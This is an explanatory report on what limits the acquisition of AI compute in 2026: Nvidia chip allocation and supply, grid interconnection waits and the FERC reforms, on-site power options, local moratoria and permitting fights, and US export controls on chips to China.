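How soon a buyer gets chips also depends on whether it is ready to use them. Huang told investors in 2024 that Nvidia tried not to allocate chips to customers whose data centers weren't ready. When the newest generation, Vera Rubin, began shipping in 2026, the first working racks went to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). All five are established cloud companies that already had places to put them.

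Smaller companies can copy some of this. SiliconANGLE advises them to sign multi-year allocation agreements, name exact quantities in their contracts and agree on a fallback, such as taking Blackwell chips if Vera Rubin is unavailable. A buyer with no history can also go through a server maker or a neocloud that already has an allocation, but must pay its margin.

### The world's stock of AI chips

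Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI corrected an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents in its estimate of the world total. It described the error as around 5 percent, which implies a total of roughly 20 million.

The stock has grown about threefold a year since 2022, as companies buy more chips and each new generation does more work. By December 2026 the total was probably closer to 50 million, though this is an extrapolation from that trend and could easily be wrong by 10 million.

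Nvidia's sales provide a rough check. Its revenue is about $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell systems and $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin. In the October quarter it sold $20 billion of Vera Rubin, or half a gigawatt. If the other $87.6 billion of data center revenue was all from Blackwell, that adds 3.5 gigawatts. By SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb of 48,000 GB300s per 100 megawatts, and allowing for the larger Vera Rubin chips, the total is nearly 1.9 million GPUs shipped in three months. A GB300 does the work of about two and a half H100s, so the Blackwell chips alone added around 4 million H100-equivalents. Google, Amazon and others added chips of their own design.

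The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, own most AI chips. In the quarter ending in July, they accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue, or 55 percent. Their share of all AI chips is higher, probably around two-thirds, because Google and Amazon also make large numbers of chips for their own data centers. Neoclouds are growing faster from a smaller base. Nvidia expected the neoclouds it works with to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. AI labs, other companies and governments own the rest, and the labs also rent much of what the cloud companies own.

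On these figures, a Blackwell GPU costs about $52,000, including its share of the server and networking, so a million dollars buys 19. An order for 10,000 would cost about $520 million and take half a percent of Nvidia's quarterly output. In late 2026, a buyer with that much money and a data center ready could plausibly get the GPUs within several months.

Owning 1 percent of the world's AI computing power is much harder. It would take about 200,000 GB300s, which would cost more than $10 billion and use up a ninth of what Nvidia produces in three months. Nvidia would have to delay deliveries to existing customers or spread the order over a year or more. If the world's total keeps tripling each year, the same chips would make up only a third of a percent of it after a year.

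## How long does it take to power a new data center?

The 200,000 GB300s in the last example would draw a little over 400 megawatts. Nvidia could supply them over about a year, but a new site of that size in the United States typically waits at least five years for a full grid connection. A developer who generates electricity on the site, or agrees to use less when the grid is short of power, can often cut the wait to about two years, and the fastest builders have cut it to months.

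### Power plants and data centers connect separately

Interconnection is the study, approval and construction needed to connect something to the grid. Power plants and data centers go through it separately, under different rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, has set standard procedures for large power plants since 2003. Local utilities and state regulators have mostly determined the process for electricity users, which engineers call loads.

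A large load is an electricity user big enough to need its own grid study. The US Department of Energy proposed a threshold of 20 megawatts in October 2025, and FERC suggested 50 megawatts in June 2026. AI data centers usually exceed both.

The "interconnection queue" in news reports is usually the list of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. Data centers aren't on that list, but they need electricity from some of the plants that are.

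### From application to power

Suppose a developer wants 300 megawatts for a site in Ohio. It applies to the local utility, says how much power it will need and when, shows that it controls the land, and pays for a study.

Engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid and simulate bad conditions, such as a major line failing during a heat wave. They check whether any line would overheat and whether the voltage would stay within limits. They also have to consider what happens if the data center suddenly stops drawing power. In July 2024, a transmission fault caused data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, and the grid's frequency spiked dangerously, according to *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP.

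In much of the country, a regional grid operator also has to confirm that the wider network can carry the power. Ohio's operator is PJM Interconnection, the country's largest, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C.

If the study finds a problem, the utility designs upgrades, orders the equipment and does the construction. A substation typically takes two or three years, and a large transmission project can take ten. When the work is finished, the utility tests the connection and energizes the site, often in stages over several years.

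The wait for a transformer can determine when a data center opens. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for large power transformers at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and at 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant. A transformer for a 100-megawatt site costs a few million dollars, perhaps a thousandth of the price of the data center with its chips, but the site can't open without one. Big developers therefore order transformers before they have chosen a site.

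### Current waits

Users that need more than 200 megawatts typically wait at least five years from their first request to the start of operations, according to the American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection*. *Large Load Reform*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, reports waits of up to seven years in some regions. Dominion Energy gave developers the same figure in 2024 for sites over 100 megawatts in Northern Virginia, which has the most data centers in the world. Seven years is therefore the wait in a very crowded market, and waits elsewhere can be much shorter.

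Some of the shorter times quoted cover only the study. For example, MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, has proposed a 120-day study process (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). It would be open only to loads over 200 megawatts with new generation in the same zone, usually the same state.

| Place | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Whole wait, over 100 MW (2024) |
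| United States generally | At least 5 years | Whole wait, over 200 MW |
| PJM | 2 years, or 1 if FERC approves a new process | Study only |
| Midwest (MISO) | 120 days, proposed | Study only, with new generation nearby |
| Great Plains (SPP) | About 90 days | Study only, with conditions on generation |

Texas runs most of its grid outside FERC's control and has generally powered new data centers faster. By the end of 2025, developers there had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large loads, over twice the Texas grid's record demand.

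A developer can also finish a data center before the local utility can power it. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that two new data centers in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years because the city's utility could not yet supply them.

### Why so many requests come to nothing

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the standard figures on proposed power plants. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect to the grid between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent, the American Public Power Association reports. More than 40 percent of projects that sign a connection agreement still drop out. The median project that signed in 2025 had waited well over three years to sign.

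Projects that get built are taking longer. Plants that opened in 2025 had spent a median of 5.9 years in the process, up from 5.1 the year before, according to the tracking company Interconnection.fyi. But their developers applied around 2019 or 2020, so the figure is weak evidence of how well recent reforms work.

Clearing the queue also doesn't guarantee construction. *What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?* (2026), by NYISO, the state's grid operator, reports that more than 100 clean energy projects have completed the process since 2019, but only 14 are under construction. Developers still need permits, equipment, financing and a buyer for the electricity.

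The old rules encouraged speculative requests. Developers could learn the cost of a connection only through a study, so they applied in many places, hoping to find a cheap one, and then withdrew their other requests. Each withdrawal changed the assumptions behind the studies of projects further back in the queue, so engineers had to redo them. In 2023 FERC told grid operators to study plants in batches, demand more money up front and meet firm deadlines. The queue has since shrunk from nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 2,061 in Berkeley Lab's latest count, which covers 2025. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), the reform appears to be working because studies now identify unworkable projects earlier and developers give up on them sooner.

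Data centers now have the same problem. A developer that plans to build one campus may ask several utilities for power, and each utility may count the whole campus in its forecast. Nobody knows how much of the forecast demand is duplicated, though some recent forecasts have fallen sharply. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts of emergency generation, instead of the 6,800 it first planned, because utilities had cut their forecasts for large loads.

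The purchase covers only the gap between supply and demand, so a modest error in the forecast can make a shortage appear or disappear. The reduction of about 6,200 megawatts cut the purchase by nine-tenths but equals only roughly 4 percent of PJM's peak demand.

### The FERC orders of June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules for large loads. The six (PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators for California, New England and New York) serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand. Their rules were mostly designed for demand that grew slowly and in small increments.

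FERC gave them 60 days to defend their existing tariffs, the documents that set the terms and prices of grid service, or propose changes in five areas:

- quicker applications and studies for large loads
- clear rules on who pays for new transmission, so that data centers do not push their costs onto others
- terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for users willing to cut their consumption
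- a way to study new power plants together with the large loads they will serve

Each operator also had 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation. The orders did not change any tariff, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Majkut and colleagues assessed the six operators' existing rules in each of the five areas and found them plausibly good enough in only 6 of the 30 cases.

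FERC later extended the deadline to November. All six grid operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, and none simply defended its old rules, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*).

PJM's proposal, Fast Energization, would cut the study from two years to one by examining power plants, transmission and large loads together. In an early version of the timetable, presented in *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak, 2026), PJM would spend three months on rapid rounds of testing, in which developers pledge growing sums to stay in the process. Full studies would then take eight months, and finishing the contracts would take one more.

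The new process would not start until late 2027, and the first batch of projects would finish in 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). A developer with money in December 2026 therefore gains little from it for now. FERC must still approve the plan, and some customers oppose it. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that one enormous combined queue would slow connections.

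### Faster connections do not create electricity

A new data center needs enough power generation as well as a grid connection. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, including 30 gigawatts from data centers. If PJM connected all of those data centers tomorrow, it could not supply them with power on the hottest days.

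In a statement quoted in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (Miller, 2026), PJM acknowledges that neither generation nor transmission is arriving quickly enough, and that the part its planners can influence is the speed of the studies. Its proposal leaves the local utility's connection process unchanged, so a developer could pass PJM's study in a year and then wait three more years for a substation.

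PJM has tried other ways to close the gap, with mixed results:

- In June FERC approved a fast track for power plants of at least 250 megawatts that can open within three years. Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*, reports that it takes up to ten requests a year for two years. Twenty plants of the minimum size would supply 5 gigawatts, though many will be larger.
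- PJM planned to start buying emergency generation on September 30, after missing its target for spare capacity. It had to postpone the purchase when FERC approved only part of the plan, as Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, describes.
- PJM also wanted to cut power to new large loads during shortages unless they had arranged matching generation. On October 9 FERC rejected most of this plan, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC found that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

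### Ways around the wait

A developer who can't wait for an ordinary connection has several alternatives. The equipment prices and lead times here are rough and come mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. A kilowatt is a thousandth of a megawatt, so $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $200 million for 100 megawatts.

| Option | Cost | Time to power | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | $2,000–2,500 per kW | 4–6 years | Full order books |
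| Small turbines or gas engines | $1,500–2,000 per kW | 1.5–3 years | Less efficient; need a pipeline and air permits |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 per kW | A few months to a year | Price; few suppliers |
| Site beside an existing plant | Negotiated power price | 1–3 years | Few suitable plants; takes power from other users |
| Flexible grid connection | Batteries, generators or lost computing time | About 2 years | Rules still incomplete |

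**Gas turbines** burn natural gas to spin a generator. Large ones are the most efficient but the hardest to get. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts and planned to build 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026, so a new customer would wait about four years, almost as long as for grid power. By November 2026 the company's total backlog, which includes grid equipment, was worth $196.7 billion, according to Gayed.

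Small turbines and piston engines can be delivered sooner because more companies make them and some can be rented. However, they use more fuel per unit of electricity. A site with no grid connection also needs spare machines to cover breakdowns and maintenance, so a 100-megawatt data center might install 130 to 150 megawatts of generating capacity.

**Fuel cells.** A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main supplier to data centers, said in 2025 that it had powered an Oracle site in 55 days. The company planned to have the capacity to make 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, enough for many ordinary buyers but only a few of the largest AI sites.

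Developers are trying on-site gas on a large scale. Majkut and colleagues cite the research firm Halcyon, which had identified 28 gigawatts of gas plants in development to power data centers directly. They expect that many of these plants will not be completed, or will connect to the grid later.

**Sites beside power plants.** A data center can draw power from a neighboring plant over a short private line, which avoids most of the transmission network. Amazon bought a campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for this purpose in 2024. FERC rejected a plan to increase the supply there, partly because of doubts about who would pay for the grid that backs up the plant. In 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner changed the arrangement to send the power over the grid. That December, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for such sites. Building next to an existing plant adds no generation,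 so other customers have to replace the power the data center takes.

With a flexible connection, a data center agrees to cut its power use when demand peaks, and can connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. This is possible because grids must meet peak demand, which may last only a few dozen hours a year, and have spare capacity the rest of the time.

The software company Camus Energy modeled six sites in one PJM utility's territory. According to IFP, Camus found that a 500-megawatt data center could reach full operation in about two years if it had a flexible connection and contributed to generating capacity. That is three to five years sooner than by the usual route. The data center would need on-site energy for 40 to 70 hours a year. Duke University researchers estimated that US grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new load with little expansion if that load accepted cuts for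 an average of 22 hours a year.

Both results come from models, and Camus sells software to utilities that want to offer such connections. The Duke estimate also covers generation across whole regions, so a particular site may still lack a transmission line. But developers can apply the idea with existing equipment, and many data centers already have backup generators.

Under PJM's proposal, as Gayed describes it, customers on the faster services would have to cut their power use within five minutes of a request. PJM would suspend a customer's service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second. A company training a model can save its progress and pause, but one using a model to answer customers' questions would have to move the work to another site or run its own generators.

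### How xAI powered Colossus in four months

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 GPUs in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. Suppliers had estimated that the project would take up to two years.

xAI moved into a disused appliance factory, so it already had a building, but the site lacked enough grid power. The first 100,000 H100s would have needed about 140 megawatts at full power, and the local utility could initially provide about 8. So xAI brought in mobile gas turbines, many of them rented, and added Tesla batteries to smooth sudden swings in demand. Grid power increased in stages, reaching 150 megawatts once a new substation was ready.

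The turbines started running before the county issued an air permit, which led to a long dispute with residents. Musk also had unusual access to chips and batteries. A competitor with the same budget but no stock of GPUs, no empty factory and more caution about permits would have taken longer.

Another quick project is the campus in Abilene, Texas, that the developer Crusoe built for Oracle and OpenAI. Crusoe started work in June 2024, and the first Nvidia racks arrived about a year later. The campus has its own gas turbines too.

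Most projects are much slower. Early in 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due that year, or 5 to 8 of about 16 gigawatts, could be late. Only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts were visibly under construction at the time. A large data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the estimate may even have been optimistic, unless developers had begun work without announcing it.

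Capacity can grow very fast despite delays on this scale. Nvidia's sales in the October quarter imply about 4 gigawatts of new systems worldwide in three months, and most buyers presumably had power available for them.

### A 100-megawatt site by grid and by gas

Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to build a 100-megawatt data center in PJM's territory. By SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb, the data center can run 48,000 GB300s. The chips and servers cost about $2.5 billion and the building perhaps another $1.2 billion. Renting out every GPU all year at $3 per GPU-hour would bring in $1.26 billion.

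If the company waits five years for an ordinary grid connection, the data center opens at the end of 2031. Its electricity costs $70 million a year, assuming a price of $80 per megawatt-hour.

If it uses gas engines instead, it installs 150 megawatts at $2,000 per kilowatt, for $300 million. It can probably open at the end of 2028, once the engines, pipeline and permits are in place. The yearly cost then looks roughly like this:

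- **Engines:** $49 million, spreading the purchase over ten years at 10 percent interest
- **Fuel:** $30 million, with gas at $4 per million British thermal units
- **Maintenance:** $10 million

The total is $89 million a year, or about $102 per megawatt-hour. That is $19 million a year, or 27 percent, more than grid power would cost, but the company opens the data center three years earlier. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting out the GPUs for those three years would bring in $3.8 billion. Rents will probably fall as newer chips arrive, but even $1 per GPU-hour would bring in nearly $1.3 billion.

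A flexible connection could be even cheaper. If the site simply shut down for 70 hours a year, it would lose about $10 million in rent. The connection would take about two years if Camus is right, and the company would have to find a utility that offers one.

The extra cost of getting power sooner is small compared with what the chips can earn, so developers have been willing to pay for inefficient turbines and expensive fuel cells. Even with that spending, the wait is still about two years. The company should also delay its chip order, because 48,000 GPUs bought today would lose much of their value before it could switch them on.

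### China

China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States. It installed roughly 540 gigawatts in 2025, while the US installed 53. About 435 gigawatts of China's total was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated capacity. Even so, the new solar and wind farms should supply an average of about 70 gigawatts, more than the rated capacity of everything the US added.

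The Chinese government also plans generation, transmission and data centers together. Since 2022 it has steered new data centers toward eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with plenty of power. Goldman Sachs has estimated that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, over three times what the bank expected all the world's data centers to need. Some of that capacity is far from big cities, which matters little for training a model but can slow services that have to respond quickly.

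A Chinese company that wants to build a 100-megawatt AI site is therefore less likely to have trouble finding electricity. Its main difficulty is getting the 48,000 GPUs, because the US restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

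## Who can refuse permission to build a data center?

The company in the 100-megawatt example can pay to get power three years sooner, but it can't run its gas engines without an air permit or build anything without local permission. In the United States, any of several public bodies can stop a data center, and local governments do so most often. Their refusals have ended many proposals and delayed some well-funded ones. But so far companies have mostly built elsewhere, and total construction has kept growing.

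### Which approvals a data center needs

Requirements vary by state, but a large project usually needs most of these.

| Approval | Who usually decides | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council, county board or township board | Whether the land may hold a data center |
| Water and sewers | Local utility, plus a state agency for wells and discharges | Supply and treatment capacity |
| Air | State environmental agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | Exhaust from turbines and backup generators |
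| Electricity supply | State utility commission | Who pays for new plants and lines |
| Gas pipeline | FERC if it crosses state lines, plus landowners | Route, environment and historic sites |

A zoning code lists what owners may build in each district. If the list includes data centers, a developer whose plans meet the rules is entitled to a permit. If the list omits them, the developer has to ask for a special permit or for rezoning, which elected officials have wide freedom to refuse. Zoning is probably the strongest tool local governments have, according to Boardman Clark's *Municipal Regulation of Data Centers*, and in Wisconsin they can use it to ban data centers outright. In some other states they need the state's approval for a ban.

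Oracle ran into three of these bodies in New Mexico, where STACK Infrastructure is developing a campus for it called Project Jupiter. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reconstructs the case from official filings. The campus was going to run on its own gas turbines. A plant that can emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year faces a much stricter air review, so the applicant split the turbines into two plants and requested limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides. The state environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. It later ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments.

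In April 2026 Oracle gave up on the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells need gas too, and the State Land Office had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May FERC began a full review of the pipeline, after the developers failed to get clearance from the state's historic preservation office in time for a quicker review. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029.

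### How a moratorium works

A moratorium is a temporary freeze on permits. Councils and legislatures typically adopt one to gain time to study data centers and write rules for them, and they often exempt projects already under construction.

Local governments that pause data center construction mostly rely on their police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. Courts ask whether the pause is reasonable. They generally uphold moratoria of six months to a year, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026). Pennsylvania is stricter, because its supreme court held in 2001 that the power to pass a zoning ordinance does not necessarily include the power to suspend one, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners twice declined to impose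 a pause after hearing doubts about their authority to do so, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

Developers have also gone to court, and WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) describes two of the cases. In North Carolina, a company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after Chatham County confirmed that the county's zoning allowed one. The company claims vested rights, meaning the county can't withdraw permission the company has already relied on. In California, a developer argues that Imperial County may use an emergency ordinance only against a current and immediate threat, and that public opposition doesn't count as one.

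A temporary moratorium can lead to a permanent rule. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments*. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, has frozen data centers through 2031 to protect its water supply, although nobody had proposed one there. A freeze that long is harder to defend as a pause for study than a one-year moratorium.

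### New York, Maine and a town near Syracuse

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state environmental permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would also add lasting requirements, including a public hearing before any approval and a benefits program for the host community, funded by the developer.

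Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, but on July 14 she issued a milder executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium in force. The order covers data centers of 50 megawatts or more and requires the state's environmental agency to set aside most applications that were still incomplete that day, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Local permits can go ahead, and data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

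The June bill could still become law, because New York's legislature can wait months before sending a bill to the governor. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that on December 2 the bill was on its way to Hochul and supporters were urging her to sign it. The bill's one-year freeze would start when she signs, so it would outlast the order by about five months. It would also cover sites between 20 and 50 megawatts.

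Maine nearly became the first state to bar large data centers. In April its legislature voted to ban those larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills supported a moratorium in principle but vetoed the bill because it had no exemption for a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay (Office of Governor Janet Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The House then voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, about 20 votes short of the two-thirds needed (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). The ban would have had little practical effect. SemiAnalysis counted less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity in Maine, though that count evidently leaves out the Jay project.

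Local moratoria can affect much bigger projects. In May the town board of Lysander, near Syracuse, unanimously adopted a six-month freeze on new data centers. A developer wanted to build a 300-megawatt data center there, and more than 350 residents came to the meeting to oppose it, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

### Residents' objections and developers' replies

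In a Gallup survey cited in Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026), 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant. Residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water use, noise and tax breaks. Many also resent the secrecy of developers, who often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that residents of Republican areas care more about property values and the changing character of the place than about the environment.

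The worry about bills has some support. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. Household bills should rise by a smaller percentage, because they also cover local wires and other costs, but households would still notice a wholesale increase at the top of that range.

Developers reply that they bring jobs and tax revenue. The Jay project's backers promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, or $5.5 million of investment per permanent job. The tax argument is stronger, at least in a town like Jay, where the mill had provided an estimated 22 percent of the tax base. The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, said she had asked for proof of the project's promises and received none.

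In March 2026, technology companies signed pledges on electricity costs at the White House, promising to build, bring or buy their own power. The pledges are voluntary, so a sceptical county has no easy way to enforce them.

### Attempts to override local refusals

President Trump has tried to speed up construction, but mostly through powers that don't extend to county zoning. One of his executive orders aims to shorten federal environmental reviews and opens federal land to data centers (Mondaq, *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth*, 2026). In April 2026 he also invoked the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to support grid equipment and large energy projects (Sofi, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, 2026). In September he said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and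 poor".

States have more direct power, because local governments get their zoning authority from them. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that exempts certified large data centers from local zoning and noise rules. But by July 2026, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). On August 3, Texas, long one of the easiest places to build, paused grid connections for data centers pending a state audit of the projects.

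### What money can do

It is a crime for an official to sell a permit, so developers offer money to the community instead. Microsoft put $31 million into a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year. Developers can also address complaints about electricity bills by paying for the grid. In Louisiana, Meta is paying for the construction and operation of power plants to supply its data center.

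Developers can also spend money on challenging a refusal in court. In Saline Township, Michigan, the local board refused to rezone farmland for a data center now priced at $16 billion. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully shutting out a legitimate business. The township settled in exchange for about $14 million toward fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects, and construction went ahead.

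These sums are small for a developer. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 100-megawatt data center in the earlier example would earn $31 million in nine days. If a larger offer reliably won approval, developers could afford to make one almost everywhere.

Some landowners don't want to sell. A Kentucky family reportedly turned down $26 million for its land. Payments to a town do little for the neighbors who will hear the fans, and those neighbors can vote the council out. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt campus after protests and a change in the zoning rules.

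A company with enough money can prepare several sites and drop any that run into trouble. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe this as standard practice among the largest operators. They often withdraw before a vote and apply in a friendlier place. This avoids a formal rejection that opponents elsewhere could point to. A refusal adds expense and delay for such a company, but a developer with only one site may lose the whole project.

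But moving to another site can mean restarting the wait for a grid connection. A site that already has power is therefore worth much more than the land alone, and losing one to a zoning vote is expensive even for a hyperscaler.

### How much construction refusals have stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects that local opposition blocked or delayed that quarter. *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a second-quarter total of 45. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a third-quarter figure from a different tracker, the climate company Relae.

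| Period | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

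Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven a year earlier. Its count leaves out delays, so the drop from 45 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition faded. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

Data Center Watch counts a two-month delay the same as a cancellation. Fortune reported a little over 20 cancellations in the first quarter, so if the two tallies cover similar projects, most of Data Center Watch's 75 were probably only delayed.

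The dollar values are even less reliable, because they are developers' announced figures, often from before they had financing or a customer. It's also unclear whether they include chips. At the earlier example's costs, $130 billion would pay for about 3.5 gigawatts of data centers with their chips, or about 11 gigawatts of empty buildings. And if a developer moves a refused project to the next county, the first site still counts as blocked.

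The research service Heatmap Pro found that local opposition led to the cancellation of 25 data center projects in 2025, which together would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is only slightly more than the roughly 4 gigawatts of systems that Nvidia sold worldwide in its October quarter.

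Total construction has not fallen. In the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis's forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1 percent. Its forecast for data centers that other companies build and lease out changed by less than 5 percent. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that most canceled projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement, so they weren't going to open in 2026 anyway. They also reject Sightline's estimate of widespread delays, saying that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more capacity under construction than Sightline had found in the whole country.

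SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and has a reason to defend them, but other evidence supports them. In May the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of six large cloud companies' 2026 capital spending to $785 billion. It considered chip shortages a more pressing constraint than local opposition. Construction starts were still rising in the fall, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*.

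Refusals could still have a larger effect later. Most data centers that opened in 2026 got their permits at least a year earlier, so this year's refusals will mainly affect capacity due in 2028 or later. Statewide pauses are also harder to avoid than county ones, and Texas matters most because developers there had asked to connect more than 410 gigawatts by April, mostly for data centers. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of the data center requests unreal, but the remaining 45 gigawatts or so are still almost four times New York's entire queue. If the Texas pause lasted for years, companies would struggle to find enough powered sites elsewhere.

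## How far do export controls limit who can buy compute?

The United States controls sales of Nvidia's best chips worldwide, so a Chinese company that is refused them can't easily buy them in another country. Even so, smugglers had probably brought the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s into China by the end of 2025, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent more abroad. Chinese buyers can still get small amounts of computing power fairly easily, but large amounts are scarce, expensive and legally risky.

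### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export license. It also claims authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology.

The main measure in the export controls is total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the number of bits corrects for that.

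The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets its main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 4,992 and the B200 about 36,000. The rule also covers some weaker chips with high performance for their area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

The restrictions apply to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm doesn't become eligible by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

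| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses for the fastest AI chips, if they also have fast links to other chips |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the test of link speed, which had let Nvidia sell slightly altered chips to China |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rule |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued in January under President Biden |
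| July 2025 | The US allows H20 sales again, but China then restricts imports |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider applications to sell the H200 to China |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips and requires licenses for five more countries |
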